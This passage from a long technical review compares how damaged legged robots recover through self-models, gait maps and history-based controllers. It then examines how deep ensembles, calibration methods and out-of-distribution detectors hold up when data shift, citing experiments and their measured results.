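| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

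The damaged robot typically needed eight tests and 66 seconds to recover. Cully and colleagues say it adapts in under two minutes, which is true of most runs, though the slowest 5% took more than 134 seconds. They also tried a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, and it usually recovered in less than 30 seconds.

The standard gait is a weak baseline because it can't change. A more informative comparison is with a similar search that had no map and had to choose all 36 settings of a gait directly. That search didn't find a working gait. The two weeks of simulation beforehand made recovery fast.

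### Is the map a model of the body?

The map comes from a simulation of the robot and predicts how fast the robot will walk with each of 13,000 gaits. If a self-model is a representation from which a system can predict its own performance, the map is a self-model. Cully and colleagues themselves describe the simulator and the method that corrects the map as predictive models, although according to the press material, the robot doesn't diagnose or understand the damage and needs only a way to measure its performance. Each test makes the map more accurate about what the damaged robot can do, but the map never records that a leg is missing.

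The map begins as a model of the intact body, which limits the damage it can handle. The 2026 paper *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* notes that methods that adapt control directly often rely on the damaged robot still resembling the earlier simulation. It adds that robots that model themselves need many more samples but can handle very large changes. A six-legged robot that loses one leg still has many gaits that barely use that leg, but a four-legged robot that loses two legs might have no gaits that barely use those two.

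The press material probably overstates the robot's abilities when it says the robot can adapt to any damage that still leaves some way of doing the job. The robot can only choose gaits from its map, and each place on the map holds the gait that was fastest for an intact robot. The map may therefore contain an ordinary walk in place of a hop that would be useful only after the loss of two legs. So the experiment shows that a robot can recover without a model of its *damaged* body, provided it has a good enough model of its intact body.

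### Training on many bodies

The third approach moves nearly all the learning into simulation, before any damage happens. In its simplest form, called domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulated robot and its surroundings during training, for example by changing the payload, the strength of the motors or the grip of the ground. A controller that responds only to its current situation then has to learn movements that work tolerably well across the whole range. This is reactive robustness, but the movements are cautious, because a gait that is safe with any load is rarely the best one for a particular load.

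Kumar and colleagues compared this with their own walking robot, whose adaptation network compresses its recent movements into eight numbers. In simulation, they kept changing the conditions as the robot walked, over slightly wider ranges than in training.

| Controller | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no estimate of conditions | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimates of load, motor strength, grip and so on | 56.5% |
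| Eight numbers learned for control | 73.5% |
| True conditions supplied | 76.2% |

The reactive controller, which estimated nothing, did fairly well. The eight numbers closed about 80% of the gap between it and the controller that received the true conditions. The controller that tried to estimate 17 physical quantities did worse than the reactive one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some of these quantities can't be told apart because they affect the robot's movement in the same way. For instance, a heavier load and weaker motors might both make the legs sag, and a controller may not need to know which is the cause.

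The real robot carried up to 12 kg, about its own weight, and crossed a patch of oily plastic with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. When it first slipped on the oil, some of the eight numbers changed, and they stayed changed while the ground was slippery. Training took a little over a day on a desktop computer. But it varied motor strength by only 10% either way, and the tests on the real robot covered loads and difficult ground but did not include broken legs.

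### Adapting from a longer history

A controller may need more than half a second of movement to learn how to walk with a locked knee. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a single controller on about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. It receives no description of the body it controls, but its memory can reach back about 18 seconds. It keeps this memory after a fall, so it can use a failed attempt to do better on the next one.

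The team then tried it on real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off another robot's lower legs, it only stepped on the spot at first. After seven or eight seconds it began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward, although a caption in the paper says this took tens of seconds. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. Training had not included three-legged robots or robots with their lower legs cut off. Liu and colleagues don't say how often each demonstration worked.

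Their simulations are more systematic. On ten robot designs that were not in its training data, LocoFormer scored 0.96 out of 1 for travelling towards a goal, and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Controllers trained specially for each robot averaged 0.99. Another controller, which received an exact description of each robot's joints and geometry but had a memory of only 64 time steps, or a little over a second, scored 0.78. The description did not make up for the shorter memory. However, the test doesn't separate the effects of description and memory, because nobody tried a controller with both the description and the long memory.

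LocoFormer seems to acquire information about its body as it moves. Liu and colleagues recorded the activity of one of its layers while it controlled four kinds of humanoid. The activity was similar at first, but after five seconds it had formed a separate cluster for each kind. Liu and colleagues call these clusters internal models. The clusters show that the network holds information about which body it is controlling, but not that it uses this information to predict how well it will do, so "implicit adaptation" is a safer description. LocoFormer also took 500 times as much computing to train as a controller for one robot.

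Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, argue for returning to an explicit description of the body. From the last 0.4 seconds of movement, their system estimates how far each joint can move, how strong it is, and how much the robot's trunk weighs. A second network uses these estimates to control the robot's walking. In simulation, this system generally did better than a controller that chose actions directly from the movement history.

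This doesn't settle the matter in favour of explicit self-models. The rival controller seems to have had the same short history, whereas LocoFormer depends on a much longer one. Li and colleagues also tested a version that estimated a learned code instead of physical quantities, and it too performed nearly as well as a controller given the true values. A separate estimate of the body apparently helped in these tests, but it didn't have to be in terms an engineer could read. Explicit estimates may have done better here than in Kumar and colleagues' comparison because Li and colleagues varied mainly two features of the body, which are easier to tell apart than 17 quantities.

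They then ran ten trials per condition on a real four-legged robot. Software restricted the movement of its front right leg, or a person put battery packs on its back. They published their scores relative to the best result, which was an 80% success rate. Those scores convert to the following percentages.

| Change | Description of the intact body | Updated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
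| Leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The improvement is large, although the robot still failed in most trials with the most severely restricted leg. In the left-hand column, the controller received a description of an intact, unloaded robot. The experiment on the real robot therefore compares a current self-model with an outdated one, and it shows that an outdated self-model can severely impair a controller that relies on it. Li and colleagues tested neither a domain-randomised controller without a body description nor a history-based one on the real robot, so we don't know how it would have done with no self-model.

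### Self-models that use a camera

Lipson has continued to work on explicit self-models, now usually learned from images. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022; since published in *npj Robotics*) describes a legged robot with 12 motors and a single forward-facing camera. The self-model takes five successive images and a proposed set of motor commands, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. The robot compares the predictions for 100 possible sets of commands and carries out the set with the best predicted result. If its actual movement differs from the prediction, it can detect that something is wrong.

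On the real robot, the camera-based version worked better than one that used a motion sensor instead, and it still worked on a checkerboard floor that was not in its training, though each average came from only three trials. To recover from damage, the robot collects new images and retrains its self-model, which is much slower than updating a memory. The self-model also ran only about five times a second, compared with 50 for Li and colleagues' controller.

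Hu and colleagues argue that self-models are worth having because a robot's tasks and surroundings change often while its body stays much the same. A tennis player who takes up badminton, for example, doesn't need to learn to run again. This is a good reason to keep a self-model for new tasks, but damage changes the body while the task stays the same. A separate self-model may still help, because the robot can retrain it without retraining everything else.

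A self-model that relies on a camera is also vulnerable to changes in the images it receives. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds make existing visual self-models worse at predicting the robot's shape, planning its movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from the background restored nearly normal performance. A controller that uses only joint and tilt sensors avoids this problem, though those sensors can fail too. Other recent work adds structure to the self-model. For example, the model in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) learns the axes along which a robot's parts move, so that a controller can plan with them.

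### What the comparisons leave open

The methods differ most in when they learn. Bongard's robot learned the layout of its body before the damage, then used another 16 movements to learn its new limb lengths. The history-based controllers do nearly all their learning beforehand.

| Method | Simulation before use | Special tests after the change | Recovery time | Changes tried on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
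| Bongard and colleagues: repaired self-model | About 260,000 simulations to model the intact body; about 300,000 more after the damage | 16 | Depends on the computer | Part of one leg lost |
| Koos and colleagues: old self-model, learned gaps | A simulation of the intact robot | 25 | 20 minutes | Legs lost or broken, motors disabled |
| Cully and colleagues: map of gaits | 40 million gaits, two weeks | Typically 8 | Typically 66 seconds | One or two legs lost, one shortened or unpowered; damaged arm joints |
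| Kumar and colleagues: half-second history | 1.3 billion steps, just over a day | None | Under a second | Loads, slippery and uneven ground |
| Liu and colleagues: history of up to 18 seconds | About 100,000 robot designs | None, or a few falls | Usually 2 to 8 seconds | Locked knee, lower legs cut off, stilts, locked wheels |
| Li and colleagues: explicit body estimates | 147 million steps for the estimator, plus training to walk | None | About 0.4 seconds to update the estimates | Restricted leg, loads |

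These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different robots with different damage, and computing advanced for almost twenty years between the first and the last. Koos and colleagues compared a repaired self-model with an unrepaired one on the same robot, but no published test seems to compare a map of gaits, a long-history controller and a modern self-model under the same damage and computing budget. Comparing LocoFormer with Cully's robot after the loss of a leg would be especially useful, because both handle damage that their designers didn't simulate.

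Recovery time also matters for safety. Kumar and colleagues point out that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical on rocky ground, because the robot would keep falling and damaging itself. A robot that needs eight tests could suffer further damage there before it finds a gait that works. A robot on a laboratory floor can run the eight tests safely, and so could a delivery robot that has stopped on an empty pavement.

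Nearly all these experiments measure how well the robot moves after damage, which may understate what an explicit self-model can do. A limping delivery robot, for example, also has to decide whether to try a ramp. Bongard's robot could simulate the climb first if it had a model of the ramp, and Cully's robot at least has a corrected estimate of its speed. LocoFormer's training produces a rough estimate of future reward, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a damaged robot could use it to avoid a climb it would fail.

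## How well do ensembles and uncertainty estimates work when the data change?

A limping robot at the foot of a ramp has to decide how far to trust its own predictions. The cheapest guide is the confidence score that most neural networks already produce. Suppose the delivery robot's camera network sorts the ground ahead into dry, wet and icy. Its last layer gives each class a raw score, say 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax then raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total. For dry ground this gives

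e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 67%,

and the other two classes get 24% and 9%. Engineers usually treat the largest probability as the network's confidence. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 100% for any image at all, so a picture of a sofa would also get a probability of being dry, wet or icy ground.

### Measuring calibration, and losing it

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

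ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For example, a network might classify 100 pictures of pavement. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it is right 90% of the time. On the other 40, its average confidence is 70% and it is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't make a network useful. If 70% of the ground in a city is dry, a network that always predicts a 70% chance of dry ground, whatever its camera shows, has an ECE of zero. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer.

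Training pushes a network somewhat toward calibration, because the usual loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But that expectation is an average over the training data, so the loss doesn't constrain the network's output for kinds of images that never occur there. Those outputs are a side effect of what the network learned from other images. If the robot's network has learned that shiny ground is wet, it may predict "wet" with 95% confidence in a square paved with polished stone and be wrong almost every time.

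Temperature scaling, a popular fix, divides all the raw scores by a constant *T* before the softmax step. With *T* = 2, the 67% above becomes 51%. Engineers choose *T* so that confidence matches accuracy on data they held back from training. *T* is therefore based on how overconfident the network was on the old data, and it stays the same when the robot reaches the polished stone.

### Five networks instead of one

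Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a method that needs few changes to ordinary training:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Create several networks of the same design, five by default, each with different random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on all the data, in a different random order.
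4. If desired, also train on copies of the inputs, each altered slightly in a direction that raises the loss.
5. In use, average the networks' probabilities.

The networks differ because training can reach many solutions, and the starting weights affect which one it finds. Since the networks are trained on the same data, they give similar answers on familiar inputs. The data constrain their answers less on unfamiliar inputs, so those answers should differ more. An older technique trains each network on its own random sample of the data. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the technique made their results worse.

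The method also works for predicting quantities. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the combined variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means. If one network predicts that a ramp will take 20 seconds and another predicts 30, each with a variance of 4, the combined prediction is 25 seconds with a variance of 4 + 25 = 29, most of which comes from the disagreement between the networks.

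The main alternative to ensembles is Bayesian averaging. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's weights, updates it on the data and averages the predictions of the settings that remain plausible. Nobody can do this exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers use approximations. The simplest, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's units, repeats this many times for the same input and averages the results. It stores only one network, but like an ensemble it needs multiple runs per prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that even exact Bayesian averaging might not be robust to shift. It assumes that one of the models under consideration is true, and perhaps none of them is after a shift.

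### Splitting doubt into two parts

An ensemble also makes it possible to ask where the doubt comes from. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution in bits: a fair coin has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For any ensemble,

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

Take two networks that each estimate the probability that the ground is wet rather than dry.

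| Members' estimates | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in the first two rows, so a robot that used only the average would treat them alike. But in the first row the two networks make fairly confident, opposite predictions, which suggests that more training data would help. In the second, neither network makes a confident prediction about the picture. Many researchers therefore interpret disagreement between networks as epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy of their individual predictions as noise in the world that no amount of data would remove.

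That reading is too generous because the average member entropy also contains any ignorance that all the members share, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Both networks might output 0.5 because neither has learned to use a faint reflection that would determine the answer. The third row could be worse, since both networks might be wrong about the polished stone and the split would show no disagreement.

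### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), then distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for the median distorted test set, then for the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of the distorted sets exceeded.

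| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked nearly as well as the other methods on mildly distorted CIFAR-10 images, but much worse than the ensemble on severely distorted ones. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first five members.

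The ensemble did not do best on every task. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the categories in data used to predict clicks on advertisements, the ensemble's median ECE was 10.0 points, slightly worse than a single network's 9.7, and dropout did best with 8.5. The ensemble still had the better Brier score at most levels of shift. The results were more worrying in a test with bacterial DNA, where networks trained on 10 classes of bacteria received sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the ensemble, the best method on this test, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right, so its confidence was far from safe to rely on.

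### Large pretrained models

The networks in that benchmark learned each task from scratch. Engineers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very broad collection of data, and adapt it to their task. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner, a different way of staining tissue, or wildlife cameras in new places. The adapted foundation models were better calibrated after the shift than models trained from scratch. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that this was due to the earlier training and not to the models being larger. Averaging three models improved calibration further, and ensembles of adapted foundation models were the best calibrated. This is good evidence for the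 sceptics' position, because the improvements came from broad training and redundancy.

In the same experiments, several repairs that improved calibration after the shift made it worse before the shift. For single models, the most reliable repair was to add pictures of unrelated textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary pictures, to the data used for choosing the temperature. This helped even with medical scans, perhaps because it makes a model less confident about everything, which is appropriate only when the model's accuracy is about to fall. In ensembles, which are already less confident, adding the textures often did harm.

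A similar effect may explain part of the apparent progress. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image models were underconfident on familiar pictures, while older ones tended to be overconfident. One of the newer models, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 3.8 for an older, less accurate model. On a new set of ImageNet-style pictures, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

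A shift in the data can improve calibration. Suppose a model is 80% confident and 90% accurate, a gap of 10 points. A shift lowers its confidence to 76% and its accuracy to 78%, so the gap shrinks to 2 points. Its confidence fell too little, but this nearly cancelled its initial underconfidence. If an engineer had first raised the model's confidence to 90% to match its accuracy, it might be 86% confident and 78% accurate after the shift, a gap of 8 points. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar pictures from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but under the most severe distortions it increased the ECE of another new model, EVA, by 3.4 points. The newer models' advantage also did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation.

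Pretraining does not always solve the problem, as tests on satellite images show. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite data or ordinary photographs, keeping each encoder fixed and training only a small classifier on top. All of them performed worse as simulated clouds and other disturbances became more severe. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, average ECE on clean images was about 2 points for both the general encoders and those pretrained on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 25 points for the general encoders and 44 for the satellite encoders, so pretraining on satellite images made overconfidence worse. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that a rule to abstain when confidence was low would have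 accepted nearly all their predictions.

Lehmann and colleagues found that deep ensembles didn't restore calibration either. This seems to contradict Roschewitz and colleagues, but the two groups built their ensembles differently. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models, several of them from different foundation models. Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed in their satellite tests, so the members of an ensemble could differ only in the small classifier. If cloud removed the useful information inside the encoder, every member lost it.

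How a model's output is converted into a confidence score also matters. Some models, such as CLIP, classify a picture by how similar it is to a written label. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that their raw similarity scores give almost equal probabilities to every class, and therefore rescales the scores to match an ordinary classifier. Using a language model's stated confidence, or the agreement among several of its answers, raises further problems.

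### Several networks or one larger one?

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute as one, and that compute could go to a single larger network instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that an ensemble performs better than its individual members, but deny that it offers anything a sufficiently good single network can't.

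Abe and colleagues first looked at disagreement among the ensemble's members. It was higher on shifted pictures than on familiar ones, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues would expect, but the members' own average uncertainty was higher too. Among pictures on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted ones. Disagreement therefore gave hardly any sign of a shift beyond what the members' own uncertainty already gave.

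Abe and colleagues next compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.084 on familiar pictures and 0.210 on shifted ones. Both improved on a single small network, mostly on the same pictures. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar pictures and 0.76 on shifted ones. The researchers also plotted many models' performance on familiar data against their performance on shifted data. The ensembles fell along the same trend that single networks tend to follow, so their better results after the shift were predictable from their better results before it.

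Ovadia and colleagues had tried a larger network as a control, and it was no better calibrated than the original under medium or severe distortion. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding because the two groups chose their larger networks differently. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many weights as one network. Abe and colleagues chose a single network that performed as well as the ensemble. They concede that such a network isn't always easy to train and that the choice between it and an ensemble may depend on the budget.

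Supporters of ensembles have replied with evidence from language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when computing is plentiful but text is scarce, several smaller models can beat one large one. For example, two models with 300 million parameters each can beat one with 600 million. The paper's explanation, borrowed from earlier theory, is that when several features would each be enough to classify most of the data, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separate networks happen to learn different ones.

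Each extra member helps much less than the one before. If the members' errors were independent, an ensemble of *M* would get 1 − 1/*M* of the greatest possible gain, which is 50% with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. This fits the earlier finding that five image networks give most of the benefit. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) uses the same term in a formula for dividing a computing budget, with an adjustable exponent in case real ensembles depart from it.

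Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the most direct reply to Abe and colleagues. They divide a language model's avoidable error into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part shows up as disagreement among the members of an ensemble, and averaging the ensemble removes it. The invisible part remains after averaging and includes the errors that all the members share. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the visible part shrinks more slowly. In one family of models that differ only in their random seeds, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. If these trends held, disagreement would account for a growing share of the avoidable error, and beyond some size an ensemble would beat a single model with the same budget.

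So far the prediction is mostly an extrapolation. In tests at equal total size or equal training compute, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger single model, though the gap generally narrowed with scale. The estimated shares also depend on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. On specialised material such as chess games, written music and chemical formulas, however, disagreement could be several times higher, and some ensembles already beat the larger model. This is relevant to robustness because some of that material was unlike the models' training data.

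They also found that in the larger public models, disagreement identified the contexts where the model fell short better than a single model's entropy did. This conflicts with the claim that disagreement adds nothing, although they had to use an even larger model as a stand-in for the truth. On present evidence, Abe and colleagues are right about image classifiers of the size they tested. A designer with a fixed budget should usually try a larger or more broadly trained model first. The case for ensembles is stronger where data are scarce or unusual.

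### Why members share blind spots

The limits of an ensemble follow from how similar its members' mistakes are. If each network's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of the average of *M* networks has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*).

With a correlation of 0.5, five networks reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more networks cannot reduce it below 50%. With a correlation of 1, extra networks do not reduce the variance at all.

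Training on the same data raises the correlation. Five networks trained on the same mushrooms can all learn to rely on cap size, because it predicted which ones were edible and no example contradicted it. They may then all classify a poisonous new species as edible with 90% confidence, as in the third row of the entropy table. Different random starting weights can lead the networks to use different clues, but only clues present in the training data.

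Using different architectures may not be enough to make an ensemble robust either. Abe and colleagues combined image networks that had different architectures but were trained on the same dataset. These ensembles were no more robust than their accuracy on images like those they were trained on would predict.

Methods that reduce the computation an ensemble needs often also reduce the disagreement between its members. Engineers can train one model partway and then split it into several copies. According to the trend fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, copies that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between independent models, and copies that share the first 90% lose about 82%. Ensembles that add small trainable modules to one finished language model retain even less disagreement. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) argues that an efficient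 ensemble needs members that behave in distinct ways, not slight variations on one solution. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded members for disagreeing, disagreement rose, but mainly because the individual models got worse.

### A minimal self-awareness or a substitute for it?

The pavement has only one state, so when five networks disagree about it, their disagreement reflects what their training has left unsettled. The robot can use this information about the system to slow down or stop, which meets the definition of functional self-awareness. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe one of their aims as testing whether a network "knows what it knows". Unlike the metacognitive loop, five networks might also flag a poisonous mushroom as uncertain before it is eaten.

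Someone who sees ensembles as an alternative to self-awareness can answer that none of the five networks represents its own competence. Their disagreement appears only when a separate step compares their outputs, and an engineer could calculate it just as well from a list. Much of the disagreement may also reflect how hard the pictures are. In experiments by Abe and colleagues, an ensemble's improvements were largely on the same pictures as a wider network's, so pictures that were hard for one design tended to be hard for another. A separate detector might learn to recognise hard pictures without any information about the network it was protecting.

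Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared disagreement between models' outputs with a simple probe that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate how far its prediction falls short. Disagreement did better in the larger public models. Comparing outputs therefore worked better than one form of access to internal states, but it required a second model, and a simple probe is a weak test of what a system could learn about itself.

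Whether disagreement among networks counts as self-awareness is partly a choice of words, but it affects the argument. If averaging five networks counts, the sceptics' own proposal already includes self-awareness, and the proposal's successes are no evidence for anything richer. Advocates of a richer self-model need cases where a measure of uncertainty alone leads to the wrong action, and a scratched lens may be one. All five of the robot's networks receive images taken through the same lens, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Even if they disagree, their disagreement doesn't distinguish a scratch from an unfamiliar kind of paving. A robot that had traced the fault to its camera could rely on its wheel sensors until someone replaced the lens.

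## Is it enough to detect unfamiliar inputs and ask for help?

If a delivery robot with a scratched lens can detect that its pictures look odd and call its operator, it doesn't have to find the scratch. Someone who doubts that machines need self-awareness can therefore propose two simple parts, an alarm for unfamiliar inputs and a rule for when to ask a person. Neither part models the robot's own abilities. The hard part is keeping both working after conditions change.

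### How a detector scores an input

An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors compute the score from an already trained classifier. The simplest detector uses the highest class probability as its score. For the pavement picture with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 67%, for dry ground, so a detector with a threshold of 60% accepts the picture.

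Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it discards their overall level. A picture of a sofa with raw scores of −1, −2 and −3 also gets a highest probability of 67%. The energy score keeps the level by taking the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by (researchers usually put a minus sign in front). This gives

log(e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 2.4 for the pavement, and
log(e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ −0.6 for the sofa.

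The energy score can tell these two pictures apart, but only because the network happened to give the sofa low raw scores.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The features are the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. If *x* is the list of features for a new picture, μ the average for the nearest class and Σ the covariance, which describes how familiar pictures vary around their class averages, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

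(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture 2 units from the average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. The second picture is much stranger because familiar pictures hardly vary along that feature.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that the highest class probability is still competitive with more elaborate scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. For scores based on the classifier's output, including the energy score, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average.

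Suppose the delivery robot takes 1,000 pictures and 20 of them are unfamiliar. At these rates, the detector raises 49 false alarms and catches at most 8 of the 20, which is at least six false alarms for every correct one. The detector may still be worth using if the mistakes are serious enough, as with the monitors in the grid experiments.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The robot's owner wants an alarm when the robot is about to make a mistake, which is different from an alarm when the robot meets something new.

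| | Robot acts correctly | Robot acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Dry concrete | A puddle that is deeper than it looks |
| Unfamiliar input | Yellow paving, as firm as the grey kind | Polished stone that the robot takes for wet ground |

Even a perfect OOD detector raises an alarm for every unfamiliar input (the bottom row), but the owner wants an alarm for every input the robot handles badly (the right-hand column). Broad training makes the mismatch worse, because it increases the number of unfamiliar inputs that the robot handles well. After a concept shift, the detector may raise no alarm at all. For example, the traffic-signal controller still receives ordinary lane counts even though their meaning has changed.

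Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores don't reliably detect unfamiliarity either. A high class probability means that the classifier rates one of its labels as much more likely than the others, and a short distance means that the picture has typical features. Training a network only to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

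Class probabilities can also make familiar pictures look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network rightly divides probability among several labels. The class probabilities could barely separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues then examined the standard repairs:

- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These measure epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited pictures of cars and trucks, it would vanish because all the plausible models would agree, but there would still be dogs. In a small test, an approximate Bayesian classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as its training set grew.
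- **Outlier exposure.** This trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures. It improved detection on most benchmarks, but cut accuracy by over 10% when familiar kinds of object appeared under changed conditions. The alarm improved at the expense of the robustness it was supposed to protect.
- **An "anything else" class.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, correctly rejected bottles and cans. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

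Modeling how common each kind of input is in the training data isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. Suppose some feature averages 0 in familiar pictures and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Values of 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar pictures. But a value of 2 is about seven times as common among unfamiliar pictures as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times rarer. A detector needs some information about the unfamiliar pictures to treat these two values differently.

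### Can a detector learn without unfamiliar examples?

Zhen Fang and colleagues studied this problem mathematically in 2022 and extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets ever closer to the best possible detector of its type as the data increase. The algorithm must do so for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

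They prove that no algorithm can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose the delivery robot has learned about puddles but has never seen an open drain, and both look like dark patches from a distance. In one city 1% of these patches are drains, and in another 80% are. The robot's training pictures contain only puddles, so they are the same whichever city it is going to. Any algorithm must therefore produce the same detector for both cities, and that detector will do badly in at least one.

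Some of the impossibility results hold even without overlap. But Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that designers should choose a detector for each setting and not expect one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is more pessimistic than practice. Roughly, uniform learnability requires a single amount of data that is enough in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which is the weaker requirement. This is a fair reply to the claim that detection is hopeless, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who doesn't know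 which case applies and so can't tell when the robot has enough data.

Li and colleagues' argument also has a practical answer. They accept that training on many classes generally improves detection, although even the largest model they tested produced features for some unfamiliar pictures that no detector could separate from those of familiar ones. The designers of a warehouse robot can collect examples of the hazards it might meet, such as forklifts and spilled pallets, so it doesn't need to detect everything that could exist. This works as long as they can list the dangers, an assumption the Maryland group rejected when it argued for self-monitoring.

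### When is asking worth the cost?

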